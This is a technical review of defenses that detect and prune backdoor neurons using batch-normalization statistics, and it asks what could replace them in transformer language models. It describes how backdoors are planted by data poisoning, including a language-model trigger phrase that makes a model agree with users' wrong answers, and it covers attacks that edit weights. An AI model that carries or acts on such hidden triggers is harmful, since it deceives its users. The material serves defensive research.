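# Batch-normalization statistics as a signal for removing backdoors, and what replaces them in transformer language models

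## Backdoors, neurons and what batch normalization stores

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. Without the trigger the network behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not find the backdoor. Defenders have therefore looked for other evidence, including in the model file. Most of that file consists of weights, the numbers that gradient descent adjusts during training to reduce the network's error. Many image networks also contain batch-normalization layers, which save the average and spread of each internal feature's values on the training data. If some of that data contained a trigger, the trigger affected these statistics. Can a defender use them to find and remove the backdoor? And what could replace them in language models, whose normalization layers (LayerNorm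 and RMSNorm) save no such statistics?

There is good evidence that the saved means and variances carry information about the training set. In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a trained network assigned the picture to a chosen class and the mean and variance at each layer came close to the saved ones. They then trained a second network on these synthetic pictures alone. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the second network reached 91.43% accuracy on real images, compared with 29.98% when the synthetic pictures had to meet only generic smoothness constraints. The original network scored 95.42%. They wrote that batch-norm layers "store the history of previously seen data". More recently, *Beyond Statistical Priors* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) described the saved means and variances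 as the usual stand-in for missing training data, and found that matching the deepest block of layers alone works nearly as well as matching them all. However, recovering what a training set looked like on average is easier than spotting a small corrupted part of it.

### Backdoors and how to measure them

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the batch-norm comparison, illustrates this with handwritten digits. The attacker stamps a white square on some of the training images and changes their labels to class 0. A network trained on the mixture learns to read ordinary digits correctly, but it also learns to assign images with the square to class 0, so it labels a 5 with the square as 0.

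The poisoning rate, written ρ, is the share of training examples that carry the trigger:

```
ρ = |D_p| / |D|
```

where D is the training set and D_p its poisoned part. Zheng and colleagues poison 10% by default. That is on the high side: Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, found 1% and 5% to be the most common rates. Attackers have other options too. In a "clean-label" attack they add the trigger but leave the labels correct, and an attacker who controls the model can skip the data and change the weights directly.

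In text, the trigger is usually a word or phrase. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put "Quartz ledger:" before the question and made the target answer agree with the user. The resulting model corrects a user who thinks the capital is Quito, but agrees if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". Backdoors can also cause behaviour other than factual errors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) includes one that switches the model's output from English to German.

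Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For an image classifier F with target class t, a function δ that adds the trigger, and N test images whose true class y is not t,

```
ASR = (1/N) · Σ 1[ F(δ(x)) = t ]
```

where the bracket counts 1 when the model predicts t and 0 otherwise. The sum leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway, since a 0 with a white square that comes back as 0 proves nothing. One of the networks that Zheng and colleagues attacked, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, had a clean accuracy of 93.86% and an ASR of 100%. Khilar's models had an ASR near 1.00 and a clean accuracy of about 0.88.

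Purification means changing a backdoored model so that the trigger no longer works but the model still behaves normally otherwise. A defense has to be judged on both, because it is trivial to reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to zero by making the model useless.

### Neurons and backdoor neurons

"Neuron" here means one channel of a convolutional layer or, in a transformer, one hidden unit of an MLP (the feed-forward part of each block). A convolutional channel slides a small filter across the image and produces one value for each location. The network then passes these values through a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron's value before that function is its pre-activation. Zheng and colleagues study pre-activations because the nonlinear function distorts the distribution of values. ReLU, for example, would cut off the whole negative side.

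The paper uses "pre-activation" in a narrower sense, which matters when reading its plots. It defines a channel's pre-activation on an image as the maximum of the channel's map, whereas a batch-norm layer averages over every location. Suppose a trigger strongly excites a channel at 9 locations of a 32 × 32 map. The maximum rises by the full height of the response, but the average over 1,024 locations rises by less than 1% of it. The dilution is milder in deeper layers because their maps are smaller.

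Earlier work had found that removing a few neurons often disables a backdoor while leaving clean accuracy almost untouched. Zheng and colleagues turn this into a definition. First comes the backdoor loss, which measures how badly the model does on triggered images when the correct answer is still the true label:

```
L_bd(F) = E[ CE( y, F(δ(x)) ) ]
```

CE is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, equal to −log of the probability that the model gives to the true class. E is the average over the data. With a working backdoor the model puts almost all its probability on the target class, so the loss is high. Next, prune one neuron, the k-th of layer l, by setting its weights to zero, and measure again. The drop in the loss is that neuron's sensitivity:

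```
α(F, l, k) = L_bd(F) − L_bd(F without neuron (l, k))
```

A backdoor neuron is one with α > τ, for some threshold τ > 0 that the researcher picks.

Pruning a neuron with a large α does not always change the model's answer. If pruning raises the probability of the true class from 0.001 to 0.01, the loss falls by about 2.3, but the model may well still answer 0. α is also defined for one neuron at a time, so if several neurons do the same job, each can have a low α because the others still do that job when it is pruned. Computing α also requires the trigger. A researcher who planted the backdoor can use α to check a defense, but a defender without the trigger needs another quantity that identifies the same neurons.

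### How batch normalization works

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced batch normalization in *Batch Normalization* to make training faster and more stable. Their image classifier matched the original model's accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps. They placed the batch-normalization layer between the convolution and the nonlinear function, so it receives and keeps statistics on each neuron's pre-activations.

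Training proceeds in mini-batches, small groups of examples. For each channel separately, the layer gathers the channel's values over all images in the batch and all locations in the map. With 128 images and a 32 × 32 map that makes m = 131,072 values x₁, …, x_m. The layer computes their mean and variance:

```
μ_B  = (1/m) · Σ x_i
σ²_B = (1/m) · Σ (x_i − μ_B)²
```

It then standardizes each value, and rescales and shifts the result:

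```
x̂_i = (x_i − μ_B) / √(σ²_B + ε)
y_i = γ · x̂_i + β
```

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The gain γ and the bias β are learned, one pair per channel. Forcing every channel to have mean 0 and variance 1 would limit what the network can represent, so the layer can undo the normalization by learning suitable values of γ and β.

None of this yet leaves a record, since μ_B and σ²_B belong to one batch and change with the next. The record exists because the network must later work on single images, and its answer should not depend on which other images happen to be in the batch. So during training the layer also keeps a moving average of the batch values. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*, the implementation in a widely used software library, the stored mean μ̃ starts at 0, the stored variance σ̃² starts at 1, and each training batch updates them with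 a default momentum of 0.1:

```
μ̃  ← 0.9 · μ̃  + 0.1 · μ_B
σ̃² ← 0.9 · σ̃² + 0.1 · (m/(m−1)) · σ²_B
```

The factor m/(m−1) is the usual correction for estimating a variance from a sample, and is negligible here. If the stored mean is 0.50 and the next batch has mean 0.70, the stored mean becomes 0.52. Some papers use "momentum" for the other coefficient, the weight on the stored value. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (Wu and Johnson, 2021), for example, gives the same rule with a momentum of 0.9.

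At inference, when the trained network is in use, the layer stops computing batch statistics and substitutes the stored values:

```
y = γ · (x − μ̃) / √(σ̃² + ε) + β
```

The moving average stored in the file mostly reflects the end of training. A batch from k steps ago has weight 0.1 × 0.9^k, so the last 22 batches carry about 90% of the total weight and the last 44 about 99%. At 128 images per batch, 44 batches are about 5,600 images, a little over a tenth of one pass through CIFAR-10. For data poisoning, this short window matters little if training shuffles the examples, because the last batches then contain triggered images at roughly the same rate ρ as earlier ones.

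The stored values can be inaccurate because each batch passed through a slightly different version of the network. Wu and Johnson found that they lag behind the current network early in training. Their solution is to hold the weights fixed after training, run many batches through the network and average the results, which is close to what Ioffe and Szegedy originally proposed. A thousand to ten thousand samples are enough. But they also found that if the batches are reasonably large and the network has finished learning, the ordinary moving average often gives equally good final accuracy.

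### Running statistics, gain and bias, and live activations

Much confusion about batch norm and backdoors comes from mixing up these quantities, all of which come in one or two numbers per channel.

| Quantity | Symbols | What sets its value | In the model file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running statistics | μ̃, σ̃² | Moving average over training batches | Yes |
| Gain and bias | γ, β | Gradient descent on the training loss | Yes |
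| Statistics of live activations | μ, σ² | Running the model on data at hand | No |

The running statistics are measurements of the training data as the network processed it. PyTorch saves them as "buffers", separate from the parameters, and gradient descent neither uses nor updates them, as Wu and Johnson point out. The gain (γ) and bias are parameters like any weight. Poisoned examples can influence them only through the loss, and a large γ does not show what values the channel took in training. LayerNorm and RMSNorm also have learned gains, so a language model's file may contain a γ, but that γ is not a record of the training data.

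A network can also retain traces of training examples in what it has learned. Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, trained five image architectures with and without batch norm on data with some deliberately wrong labels. The versions with batch norm fitted more of the wrong labels, and in further tests an attacker could tell more reliably which images had been in the training set. They attribute this to the ratio of γ to the batch standard deviation, which increases the influence of unusual examples during training. This memorization is part of the network's learned behaviour, so it would remain if someone deleted the running statistics from the file and measured new ones.

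A defender collects live activations by running the model on their own inputs and recording each channel's values. The mean and variance of these activations describe only those inputs. Defenders can measure them in any network, including a language model. The vision method compares live statistics from clean images with the layer's running statistics, which are poisoned because the layer averaged over triggered images during training. A defender with a language model and clean text can measure the live statistics but has no statistics from training to compare them with.

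A defender can also overwrite these statistics by accident, because a batch-norm layer left in training mode keeps updating its buffers with whatever data passes through it. At the default momentum, 22 batches of clean images would replace about 90% of what the defender wanted to read.

### What the defender has

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense (2026)* distinguishes two kinds of defender. A training-time defender controls training and holds the data, some of which may be poisoned. A post-training defender receives a finished model and can inspect and change its parameters. Neither defender knows the trigger. Abad and colleagues classify nearly 60% of the defenses in their review as post-training, which fits the current practice of downloading models from someone else.

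The post-training defender almost always has some clean data, and Abad and colleagues call a trusted clean set a standard assumption. They object to methods that require clean examples from the original training set, which someone who downloads a model will rarely have, and think it fairer to assume fresh data of the same kind. The amounts are modest. Zheng and colleagues allow 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for the larger Tiny-ImageNet. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, call 5% of the data the standard budget for vision defenses. For vision-language models, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) gives the competing defenses 500 to 1,000 clean samples.

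Defenders of language models start with similar access and knowledge. In *Plato's Form (2026)*, they have the model's parameters and held-out clean data, and can train further models on public or synthetic text. They do not have the training data, and do not know the trigger, the output it produces or even the kind of task in which it operates.

So the post-training defender can measure clean accuracy, but not the attack success rate or any neuron's α. Batch-norm statistics-based pruning (BNP) needs only the model and the clean samples, because it prunes neurons whose running statistics differ from those computed on clean data. The companion method, entropy-based pruning (EP), prunes neurons whose pre-activations on the poisoned training set are far from Gaussian, so it needs data this defender doesn't have.

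## Finding backdoor neurons by comparing stored statistics with clean data

Batch-norm statistics-based pruning (BNP) grew out of an observation about single neurons. Zheng and colleagues ran 1,000 images through a backdoored ResNet-18, with and without the trigger, and plotted each neuron's pre-activations. The clean and triggered images produced nearly the same distribution in a typical benign neuron, but two separate peaks in a typical backdoor neuron. When a network trains on poisoned data, its batch-norm layers average over both peaks, whereas clean images produce only one.

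### The mixture assumption

Take one neuron. Let its pre-activations have mean μ and variance σ² on clean images, and mean μ′ and variance σ′² on the same images with the trigger. Zheng and colleagues assume that both groups are Gaussian, so that on a training set with poisoning rate ρ the pre-activation φ follows a mixture:

```
φ ~ (1 − ρ) · N(μ, σ²) + ρ · N(μ′, σ′²)
```

A value comes from the clean Gaussian with probability 1 − ρ and from the triggered one with probability ρ. A further condition concerns the distance between the two Gaussians. In a benign neuron, both the means and the variances differ by less than some small ε, while in a backdoor neuron the means differ by far more than ε.

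The Gaussian assumption has some theoretical support. A pre-activation is a sum of many weakly dependent terms, so in a wide network with random weights the central limit theorem makes it roughly Gaussian. Training weakens this argument, and Zheng and colleagues claim only that pre-activations in trained networks are approximately Gaussian. They have no similar derivation for the condition on the means, which they base on what they saw in their plots, and they say their methods work only when it holds.

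The condition also assumes that the neurons whose removal weakens the backdoor, and no others, shift when the trigger appears. But a neuron could respond strongly to a white square without influencing the answer. BNP would prune that neuron too, which might reduce clean accuracy.

### What the layer stores

The mean of the mixture is the weighted average of the two means:

```
μ̃ = (1 − ρ)μ + ρμ′ = μ + ρ(μ′ − μ)
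```

For the variance, take the average of the squares and subtract the square of the average. The clean group has an average square of σ² + μ² and the triggered group has σ′² + μ′², so

```
σ̃² = (1 − ρ)(σ² + μ²) + ρ(σ′² + μ′²) − μ̃²
   = (1 − ρ)σ² + ρσ′² + ρ(1 − ρ)(μ′ − μ)²
```

The first two terms of the last line give the average variance within the groups. The third is the variance between the groups, which grows with the square of the distance between their means. A trigger that greatly shifts a neuron's mean therefore increases the stored variance even if the variance within each group is small.

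These formulas hold for any two distributions with the given means and variances, Gaussian or not. They therefore also apply to the statistics batch norm stores, if μ, σ², μ′ and σ′² describe all the values in a channel's map rather than just the maximum.

### From statistics to a pruned network

The defender runs the clean images through the network in inference mode, which leaves the stored values untouched, and computes the mean μ and variance σ² of what enters each batch-norm channel. The next step is to measure how far these are from the stored μ̃ and σ̃². Zheng and colleagues treat each pair as a Gaussian and use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which has a closed form in this case:

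```
KL = log(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²) / (2σ̃²) − 1/2
```

The divergence is zero when both pairs agree. A difference in either the mean or the variance makes it positive.

Each layer l then has a list K_l of divergences, one per channel, and the defender prunes every channel whose divergence exceeds

```
τ_l = mean(K_l) + u · std(K_l)
```

where std is the standard deviation across the layer's channels. Zheng and colleagues set u = 3 for CIFAR-10 and u = 4 for Tiny-ImageNet. The method ends there, with no retraining. BackdoorBench's *defense.bnp*, the documentation of a widely used implementation, describes the same two steps and adds a sweep over many values of u. A defender without triggered images could use such a sweep to see how clean accuracy depends on u, but not how the ASR does.

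Because the threshold is relative to the mean and standard deviation of each layer's divergences, it works whether those divergences are all tiny or all large. The threshold also limits how many channels BNP can remove. Fewer than 1/(1 + u²) of a layer's channels can lie more than u standard deviations above the mean, so BNP can remove less than a tenth of them at u = 3 and less than about 6% at u = 4. If a trigger shifted 60 of a layer's 512 channels equally and left the rest alone, the 60 would raise the mean and standard deviation so much that none of them would cross the threshold at either setting. BNP therefore depends on backdoor neurons being rare within each layer, as Zheng and colleagues assume.

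The same rule could also prune channels from a network without a backdoor, since the largest divergence in a layer may well exceed the threshold of three standard deviations. Pruned channels are therefore not proof that the model had a backdoor.

BNP compares the model's stored statistics, which come from poisoned training data, with statistics from the defender's own clean images. This reverses ordinary anomaly detection, where the stored reference describes normal behaviour and the new data are under suspicion. The defender needs both sets of statistics because even a backdoor neuron looks normal on clean images, which don't contain the trigger.

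### A worked example

Let a backdoor neuron follow N(0, 1) on clean inputs and N(5, 1) on triggered ones. At a poisoning rate of 10% the stored mean is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the stored variance is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 25 = 3.25. The divergence is then

```
KL = log(√3.25) + (1 + 0.5²) / (2 × 3.25) − 1/2
   ≈ 0.589 + 0.192 − 0.5
   ≈ 0.28
```

The same calculation at lower rates gives much smaller numbers.

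| Poisoning rate ρ | Stored mean | Stored variance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 3.25 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.012 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 1.025 | 0.00016 |

The divergence falls roughly with the square of ρ. To see why, write d for the distance between the means in units of σ, and let both groups have the same variance. For small ρ,

```
KL ≈ ρ² · (d²/2 + d⁴/4)
```

The approximation requires ρd² to be well below 1. At ρ = 10% and d = 5, ρd² is 2.5, which is why the first tenfold cut in ρ in the table reduces the divergence by a factor of only 23. The second cut reduces it by a factor of 76, and with further tenfold cuts the factor would approach 100.

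In the approximation, d²/2 comes from the shifted mean and d⁴/4 from the inflated variance. With d = 5, these terms are 12.5 and about 156, so the variance contributes more than 90% of the signal. The mean contributes more only when d is below √2. A defender who compared only the means would miss most of the evidence for a strong backdoor neuron.

### How much clean data the comparison needs

The defender estimates the clean statistics from a finite sample, so even a benign neuron can show some divergence. Suppose such a neuron's stored statistics are exactly right and the defender draws n independent clean values from it. The squared error averages about σ²/n for the estimated mean and about 2σ⁴/n for the estimated variance, where σ² is the neuron's true variance. When these errors are small, each adds about 1/(2n) to the expected divergence, for a total of about 1/n.

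With 500 clean values, the noise is about 0.002. In the example, the signal is about 140 times the noise at 10% poisoning, about six times at 1%, and about a twelfth at 0.1%.

Unlike in this idealised case, a convolutional channel in a real network produces many values per image. This reduces the noise, though by less than the same number of independent values would, because neighbouring locations are correlated. The stored statistics are also noisy. With a momentum of 0.1, the moving average is about as precise as a plain average over 19 batches, or about 2,400 images at 128 per batch. At one value per image, this adds about 0.0004 to the noise, and collecting more clean images does not reduce it.

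Averaging over many locations also weakens the signal of a small trigger. At a poisoning rate of 10%, if the shift of 5 occurs at only 9 locations of a 32 × 32 map, fewer than 0.09% of the values the layer averages are shifted, and the divergence drops from 0.28 to about 0.00013. If the shift instead covers 4 locations of a deeper layer's 4 × 4 map, 2.5% of the values are shifted and the divergence is about 0.05.

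In the appendix, Zheng and colleagues plot the measured divergences for one layer under each of four attacks. For BadNets, which stamps a small patch on the image, the scale goes up to about 0.002. For Blended, which spreads a faint second picture over the whole image, it reaches about 0.8 in the same layer, so no fixed cutoff would suit both attacks. The plots also compare each neuron's divergence with its sensitivity α, the drop in backdoor loss when that neuron is pruned. BNP picked out the most sensitive neurons, along with some false positives.

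### Entropy-based pruning

Entropy-based pruning (EP) is for a defender who holds the poisoned training set but does not know which examples are poisoned. The defender trains a network on the data, which gives it the backdoor, and then passes the data through it again. For every image, EP takes the maximum of each channel's map. It standardizes these values to mean 0 and variance 1 and measures how far their distribution is from a Gaussian by its differential entropy:

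```
h(Z) = − ∫ p(z) log p(z) dz
```

where p is the density of Z. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest differential entropy. The proof is short. Let g be the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as p. Because log g is a quadratic function of z, its average depends only on the mean and the variance, and is therefore the same under p as under g. It follows that

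```
KL(p, g) = h(g) − h(p)
```

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions coincide, so any mixture of two distinct humps has lower entropy than a Gaussian of equal variance. A standard Gaussian has an entropy of about 1.42 (with natural logarithms). The standardized neuron in the worked example, at 10% poisoning, has an entropy about 0.27 lower.

EP prunes the neurons whose entropy lies more than u standard deviations below their layer's mean. It needs the poisoned data because the second hump in a backdoor neuron's distribution appears only when triggered images pass through the network. On clean images, its distribution would look as Gaussian as those of other neurons in the layer.

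BNP requires the stored statistics and a set of clean data, while EP requires neither because its reference is the shape of a Gaussian. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defenses, lists EP among the methods that use the batch-norm layer, but EP is defined using only live activations, which are available in any network.

EP uses no clean set, so it can prune normal neurons along with backdoor neurons. CIFAR-10 has ten equally large classes, so a neuron that responds only to horses has 10% of its values in a separate hump, and entropy alone cannot distinguish it from a backdoor neuron at 10% poisoning. BNP avoids this error if the clean set contains the usual share of horses, because the hump then affects both the stored statistics and those computed on the clean set. In the experiments, EP reduced clean accuracy only slightly, so such neurons were either uncommon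 or dispensable.

### The experiments

Zheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They poisoned 10% of the training data, their default rate, and gave the defender 500 or 5,000 clean images.

The attacks use different kinds of triggers. BadNets used a random 3 × 3 patch on CIFAR-10 and a 5 × 5 patch on Tiny-ImageNet. Its all-to-one version makes the network classify every triggered image as class 0, and its all-to-all version makes it classify each triggered image as the class after the correct one. The clean-label attack also perturbs the images so that the network learns to rely on the patch. Refool adds a pattern resembling a reflection in a window, and WaNet slightly warps the image. The input-aware attack and SSBA give each image its own trigger.

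The comparison includes several existing defenses, among them plain fine-tuning on the clean images. Neural attention distillation (NAD) also fine-tunes the model, using a fine-tuned copy of it as a teacher. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes the neurons that are most sensitive to small adversarial changes in their weights. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate (ASR), in percent, on CIFAR-10.

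| Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | NAD | ANP | EP | BNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 93.86 / 100.00 | 92.22 / 2.16 | 93.36 / 2.43 | 93.47 / 3.53 | 93.88 / 0.86 | 93.60 / 1.60 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 94.60 / 93.89 | 92.03 / 60.76 | 92.18 / 2.06 | 90.29 / 86.22 | 94.49 / 0.61 | 94.25 / 0.72 |
| Clean-label | 94.99 / 98.83 | 92.88 / 95.73 | 91.36 / 15.31 | 91.13 / 11.76 | 94.42 / 0.91 | 94.14 / 7.03 |
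| WaNet | 94.11 / 99.67 | 92.93 / 9.37 | 93.08 / 3.05 | 94.12 / 0.51 | 93.79 / 2.80 | 94.05 / 3.39 |
| Blended | 94.17 / 99.62 | 93.90 / 90.27 | 92.72 / 1.61 | 93.66 / 5.03 | 93.67 / 2.24 | 94.17 / 2.71 |
| Refool | 94.24 / 98.40 | 91.68 / 17.78 | 91.64 / 6.74 | 91.71 / 26.96 | 93.35 / 8.90 | 93.69 / 6.48 |
| Input-aware | 93.87 / 97.91 | 91.78 / 9.52 | 92.11 / 19.45 | 93.52 / 10.61 | 93.17 / 0.94 | 93.15 / 0.64 |

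Even without a backdoor, the ASR would not be zero, because a ten-class network that is wrong 6% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly, sends about 0.7% of images to any given wrong class. An ASR near that level means the trigger has little effect left. BNP reached that level on two of the seven attacks and came fairly close on BadNets all-to-one. A weak backdoor remained on the clean-label attack and Refool. The paper's text gives an ASR below 1% for both methods, which does not match the 7.03% in its table.

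BNP never lost more than 0.85 percentage points of clean accuracy, whereas NAD and ANP both lost over 3.5 on the clean-label attack. BNP also had a lower attack success rate than either method on five attacks. Both did better than BNP on WaNet, and NAD also did better on Blended.

Tiny-ImageNet proved much harder for the older defenses.

| Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | NAD | ANP | EP | BNP |
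|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 61.36 / 97.38 | 46.93 / 99.84 | 44.20 / 90.13 | 53.85 / 4.02 | 60.68 / 0.86 | 61.60 / 1.60 |
| Clean-label | 65.61 / 56.58 | 61.19 / 63.20 | 62.80 / 17.35 | 59.69 / 3.64 | 64.47 / 0.10 | 64.86 / 0.05 |
| WaNet | 61.47 / 99.98 | 54.28 / 99.96 | 53.40 / 99.98 | 54.82 / 86.98 | 60.53 / 0.02 | 61.58 / 0.01 |
| Refool | 53.26 / 80.61 | 47.09 / 91.77 | 51.06 / 70.63 | 50.67 / 0.21 | 51.29 / 17.07 | 52.41 / 23.79 |
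| Blended | 62.85 / 99.83 | 56.83 / 29.12 | 57.35 / 55.60 | 62.49 / 0.61 | 60.67 / 0.69 | 60.77 / 0.85 |
| Input-aware | 61.40 / 98.28 | 52.39 / 99.10 | 53.32 / 98.85 | 61.39 / 4.67 | 61.26 / 0.60 | 61.30 / 0.60 |
| SSBA | 66.51 / 99.78 | 52.39 / 33.19 | 52.52 / 25.08 | 60.98 / 1.01 | 64.20 / 0.11 | 64.64 / 0.01 |

On WaNet, BNP cut the ASR from 99.98% to 0.01%, while fine-tuning and NAD lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 points without weakening the backdoor. Refool is the clear exception, where BNP left an ASR of 23.79% and EP left 17.07%. ANP reduced it to 0.21% but lost about two more points of accuracy than BNP. Zheng and colleagues' claim that their methods "totally remove the backdoor" on this dataset is wrong for Refool.

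Refool's clean and triggered groups seem to have closer means and variances than those of the other attacks. This is consistent with a test that varied the number of clean CIFAR-10 images from 10 to 500. Ten images were enough against BadNets, Blended and the clean-label attack, and more images made the results steadier but no better on average. Refool clearly needed more images before the attack success rate came down. With one value per image, ten images would give a noise of about 0.1, uncomfortably close to the 0.28 in the worked example. Ten were probably enough for the other attacks because each feature map provides values at many locations.

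The appendix also lists how many neurons each method must prune, starting with the ones it ranks as most suspicious, before the ASR drops below 10%. Out of about 4,800 neurons in ResNet-18, BNP needed to prune 3 for BadNets all-to-one (ANP needed 4), 2 for Blended (ANP 27), 6 for Refool (ANP 186), 13 for WaNet (ANP 3) and 71 for the clean-label attack (ANP 256). So a backdoor can depend on only a few channels, and BNP usually ranks those channels near the top. But the researchers had to measure the ASR to know when to stop pruning. With the fixed threshold, BNP still left Refool with an ASR of 6.48% on CIFAR-10, so the small count for Refool does not mean that a defender could remove the rest of the backdoor as easily.

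BNP is also fast because it needs one pass over the clean images and some arithmetic on a few thousand pairs of numbers. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, it took 0.39 seconds, compared with 10.69 for EP, 12.35 for fine-tuning and 25.68 for ANP.

### Tests by other groups

Other researchers have had more mixed results with BNP. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey with its own experiments, compared 16 defenses against eight attacks, using three datasets, four architectures and three poisoning rates, in more than 122,000 runs. BNP's median ASR was low and it reliably preserved clean accuracy, but in a sizeable minority of settings much of the backdoor survived. Its typical result was only about as good as that of fine-pruning, a 2018 method. BNP performed about as well with as few as two clean images per class as it did with more, which supports the ten-image result.

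The survey and the original paper disagree most sharply about Blended. In the survey, BNP did worse against Blended than any other defense, while Zheng and colleagues had reduced it to 2.71% and 0.85%. Different architectures may partly explain this. The survey's ResNet places batch norm before each convolution, so some of its batch-norm layers receive a sum of several earlier outputs, and a suspicious channel in such a layer does not correspond to one filter that the defender can prune. The survey also included lower poisoning rates. But neither difference would obviously affect Blended more than other attacks, so the conflict remains unexplained.

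The survey also questions the evidence for the central assumption. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the mismatch between stored and clean statistics with a single backdoor neuron, but do not show how the divergences are distributed across all layers. The appendix plots partly address this, but they cover only one layer per attack. When discussing a different pruning method, the survey notes that most filters respond at least slightly to the trigger and do not fall into two clusters. If this holds generally, neurons do not divide sharply into benign and backdoor ones, and any threshold will leave some of the backdoor behind or remove some useful neurons.

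Zheng and colleagues present tolerance to a wide range of u as an advantage of both EP and BNP. *BackdoorBench*, however, found that EP's threshold had a very strong effect on both ASR and clean accuracy in tests with BadNets and Blended at 5% poisoning. It did not report this for BNP, but did find that the success of both methods varied widely from attack to attack. A defender with a new dataset cannot measure ASR, and so has no direct way to choose between u = 3, which suited CIFAR-10, and u = 4, which suited Tiny-ImageNet. Abad and colleagues also found in their own experiments that good results on easy datasets often did not carry over to harder ones, and over 73% of the defenses they reviewed had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Tiny-ImageNet is somewhat harder, but its images are only 64 pixels wide.

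### What BNP requires

The method works only if all of the following hold, at least approximately.

1. The model has batch-norm layers, and their running statistics come from the training that created the backdoor. An attacker who edits the weights afterwards leaves statistics that never included the trigger, and one who controls the file can also rewrite the statistics. Zheng and colleagues left attacks that plant the backdoor by editing weights out of their evaluation.
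2. Triggered examples made up enough of the last training batches to move the stored values by more than the noise.
3. The trigger changes the mean or variance of individual channels. A change in how channels vary together, with each channel's own mean and variance intact, would produce no divergence.
4. The channels that shift are the ones that cause the backdoor, and the network can lose them without much harm to its ordinary accuracy.
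5. Such channels are a small minority in their layer, because the threshold looks for outliers.
6. The defender's images are free of the trigger and otherwise resemble the training data. If they are darker or blurrier, benign channels will diverge as well. In a test of mild mismatch, Zheng and colleagues replaced 10% of the images with distorted ones. The ASR stayed below 1.6%, but under artificial snow the clean accuracy fell from 93.60% to 90.99%, presumably because BNP had pruned useful neurons.

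## Other vision defenses that use batch-norm layers

Several defenses besides BNP work through batch-norm layers. BNP compares a layer's stored statistics with clean ones, but most of the others use the layer differently. Some overwrite its mean and variance, and others use its gain and bias. Whether a method could work in a model without batch norm depends on which quantity it takes from the layer.

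### Matching the suspect model's statistics

*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) defends malware classifiers, which label a program as malicious or benign from a list of its features. The attacker wants the classifier to label malware as benign when the malware carries the trigger. The defender has the trained model and a small set of clean, labelled programs.

In the first phase of PBP, the defender trains a new network from random weights on the clean set, with the loss

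```
L = CE + λ · Σ_l ( ‖μ_l − μ′_l‖ + ‖σ²_l − σ′²_l‖ )
```

where CE is the classification loss, μ_l and σ²_l are the means and variances at layer l of the suspect model, and μ′_l and σ′²_l are those of the new network. The defender wants this network only for its gradients. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a network trained to reproduce the suspect model's statistics has to rebuild the backdoor, so they mark the 5% of neurons in each layer with the largest gradients. In the second phase, the defender adds Gaussian noise to the suspect model's weights and fine-tunes it on the clean set. Ordinary steps alternate with steps that reverse the sign of the gradient for the marked neurons.

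It is unclear whether PBP uses the running statistics. The text describes matching the means and variances that the suspect model recorded in training, which were computed partly on triggered programs. In the equation and the algorithm, however, both sets of statistics come from passing the same clean batch through the two networks. Neither set then includes triggered programs, and nothing in the loss would force the new network to rebuild a backdoor. The new network also starts from random weights, so only the matching term makes its neurons correspond to those of the suspect model, and a neuron can have the right mean and variance while computing something different.

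The main results are for two datasets, EMBER (Windows programs) and AndroZoo (Android apps), with a clean set a tenth the size of the training data. On EMBER, PBP cut the ASR from about 99% to 15–18% and lowered clean accuracy by about 2.5 points, while five other fine-tuning methods left the ASR above 99%. On AndroZoo, where the attack protects only one malware family, PBP cut the ASR from 83–100% to 0.9–13%.

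The running statistics probably contribute little to PBP, because its EMBER result was nearly the same at 0.5% poisoning (17.83%) as at 5% (17.58%). The gap between stored and clean statistics is far smaller at the lower rate, so PBP should do much worse there if it relied on that gap.

Some of PBP's improvement on EMBER may also be unrelated to the backdoor. The trigger there consists of feature values typical of benign programs, and it fooled even a cleanly trained model 70% of the time. PBP reduced the ASR far below 70%, and the accuracy it lost came from labelling benign programs as malware, so it seems to have made the classifier more likely to label any program as malware. When the clean set was reduced to 1% of the AndroZoo training data (983 apps), the ASR stayed at or below 4%, but clean accuracy fell as low as 91.3%. About 90% of the apps are benign, so a classifier that labelled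 every app benign would score almost as well. The clean set also has to include a variety of malware families. The ASR stayed at 100% when the set contained only three families and fell to 0.62% when it contained about 30.

PBP also works on images. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%, the ASR after PBP was between 0.07% and 8.48%, and accuracy fell by two to three points. Accuracy fell less with BNP on the same dataset, but the attacks and poisoning rates differ.

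### Moving triggered activations back

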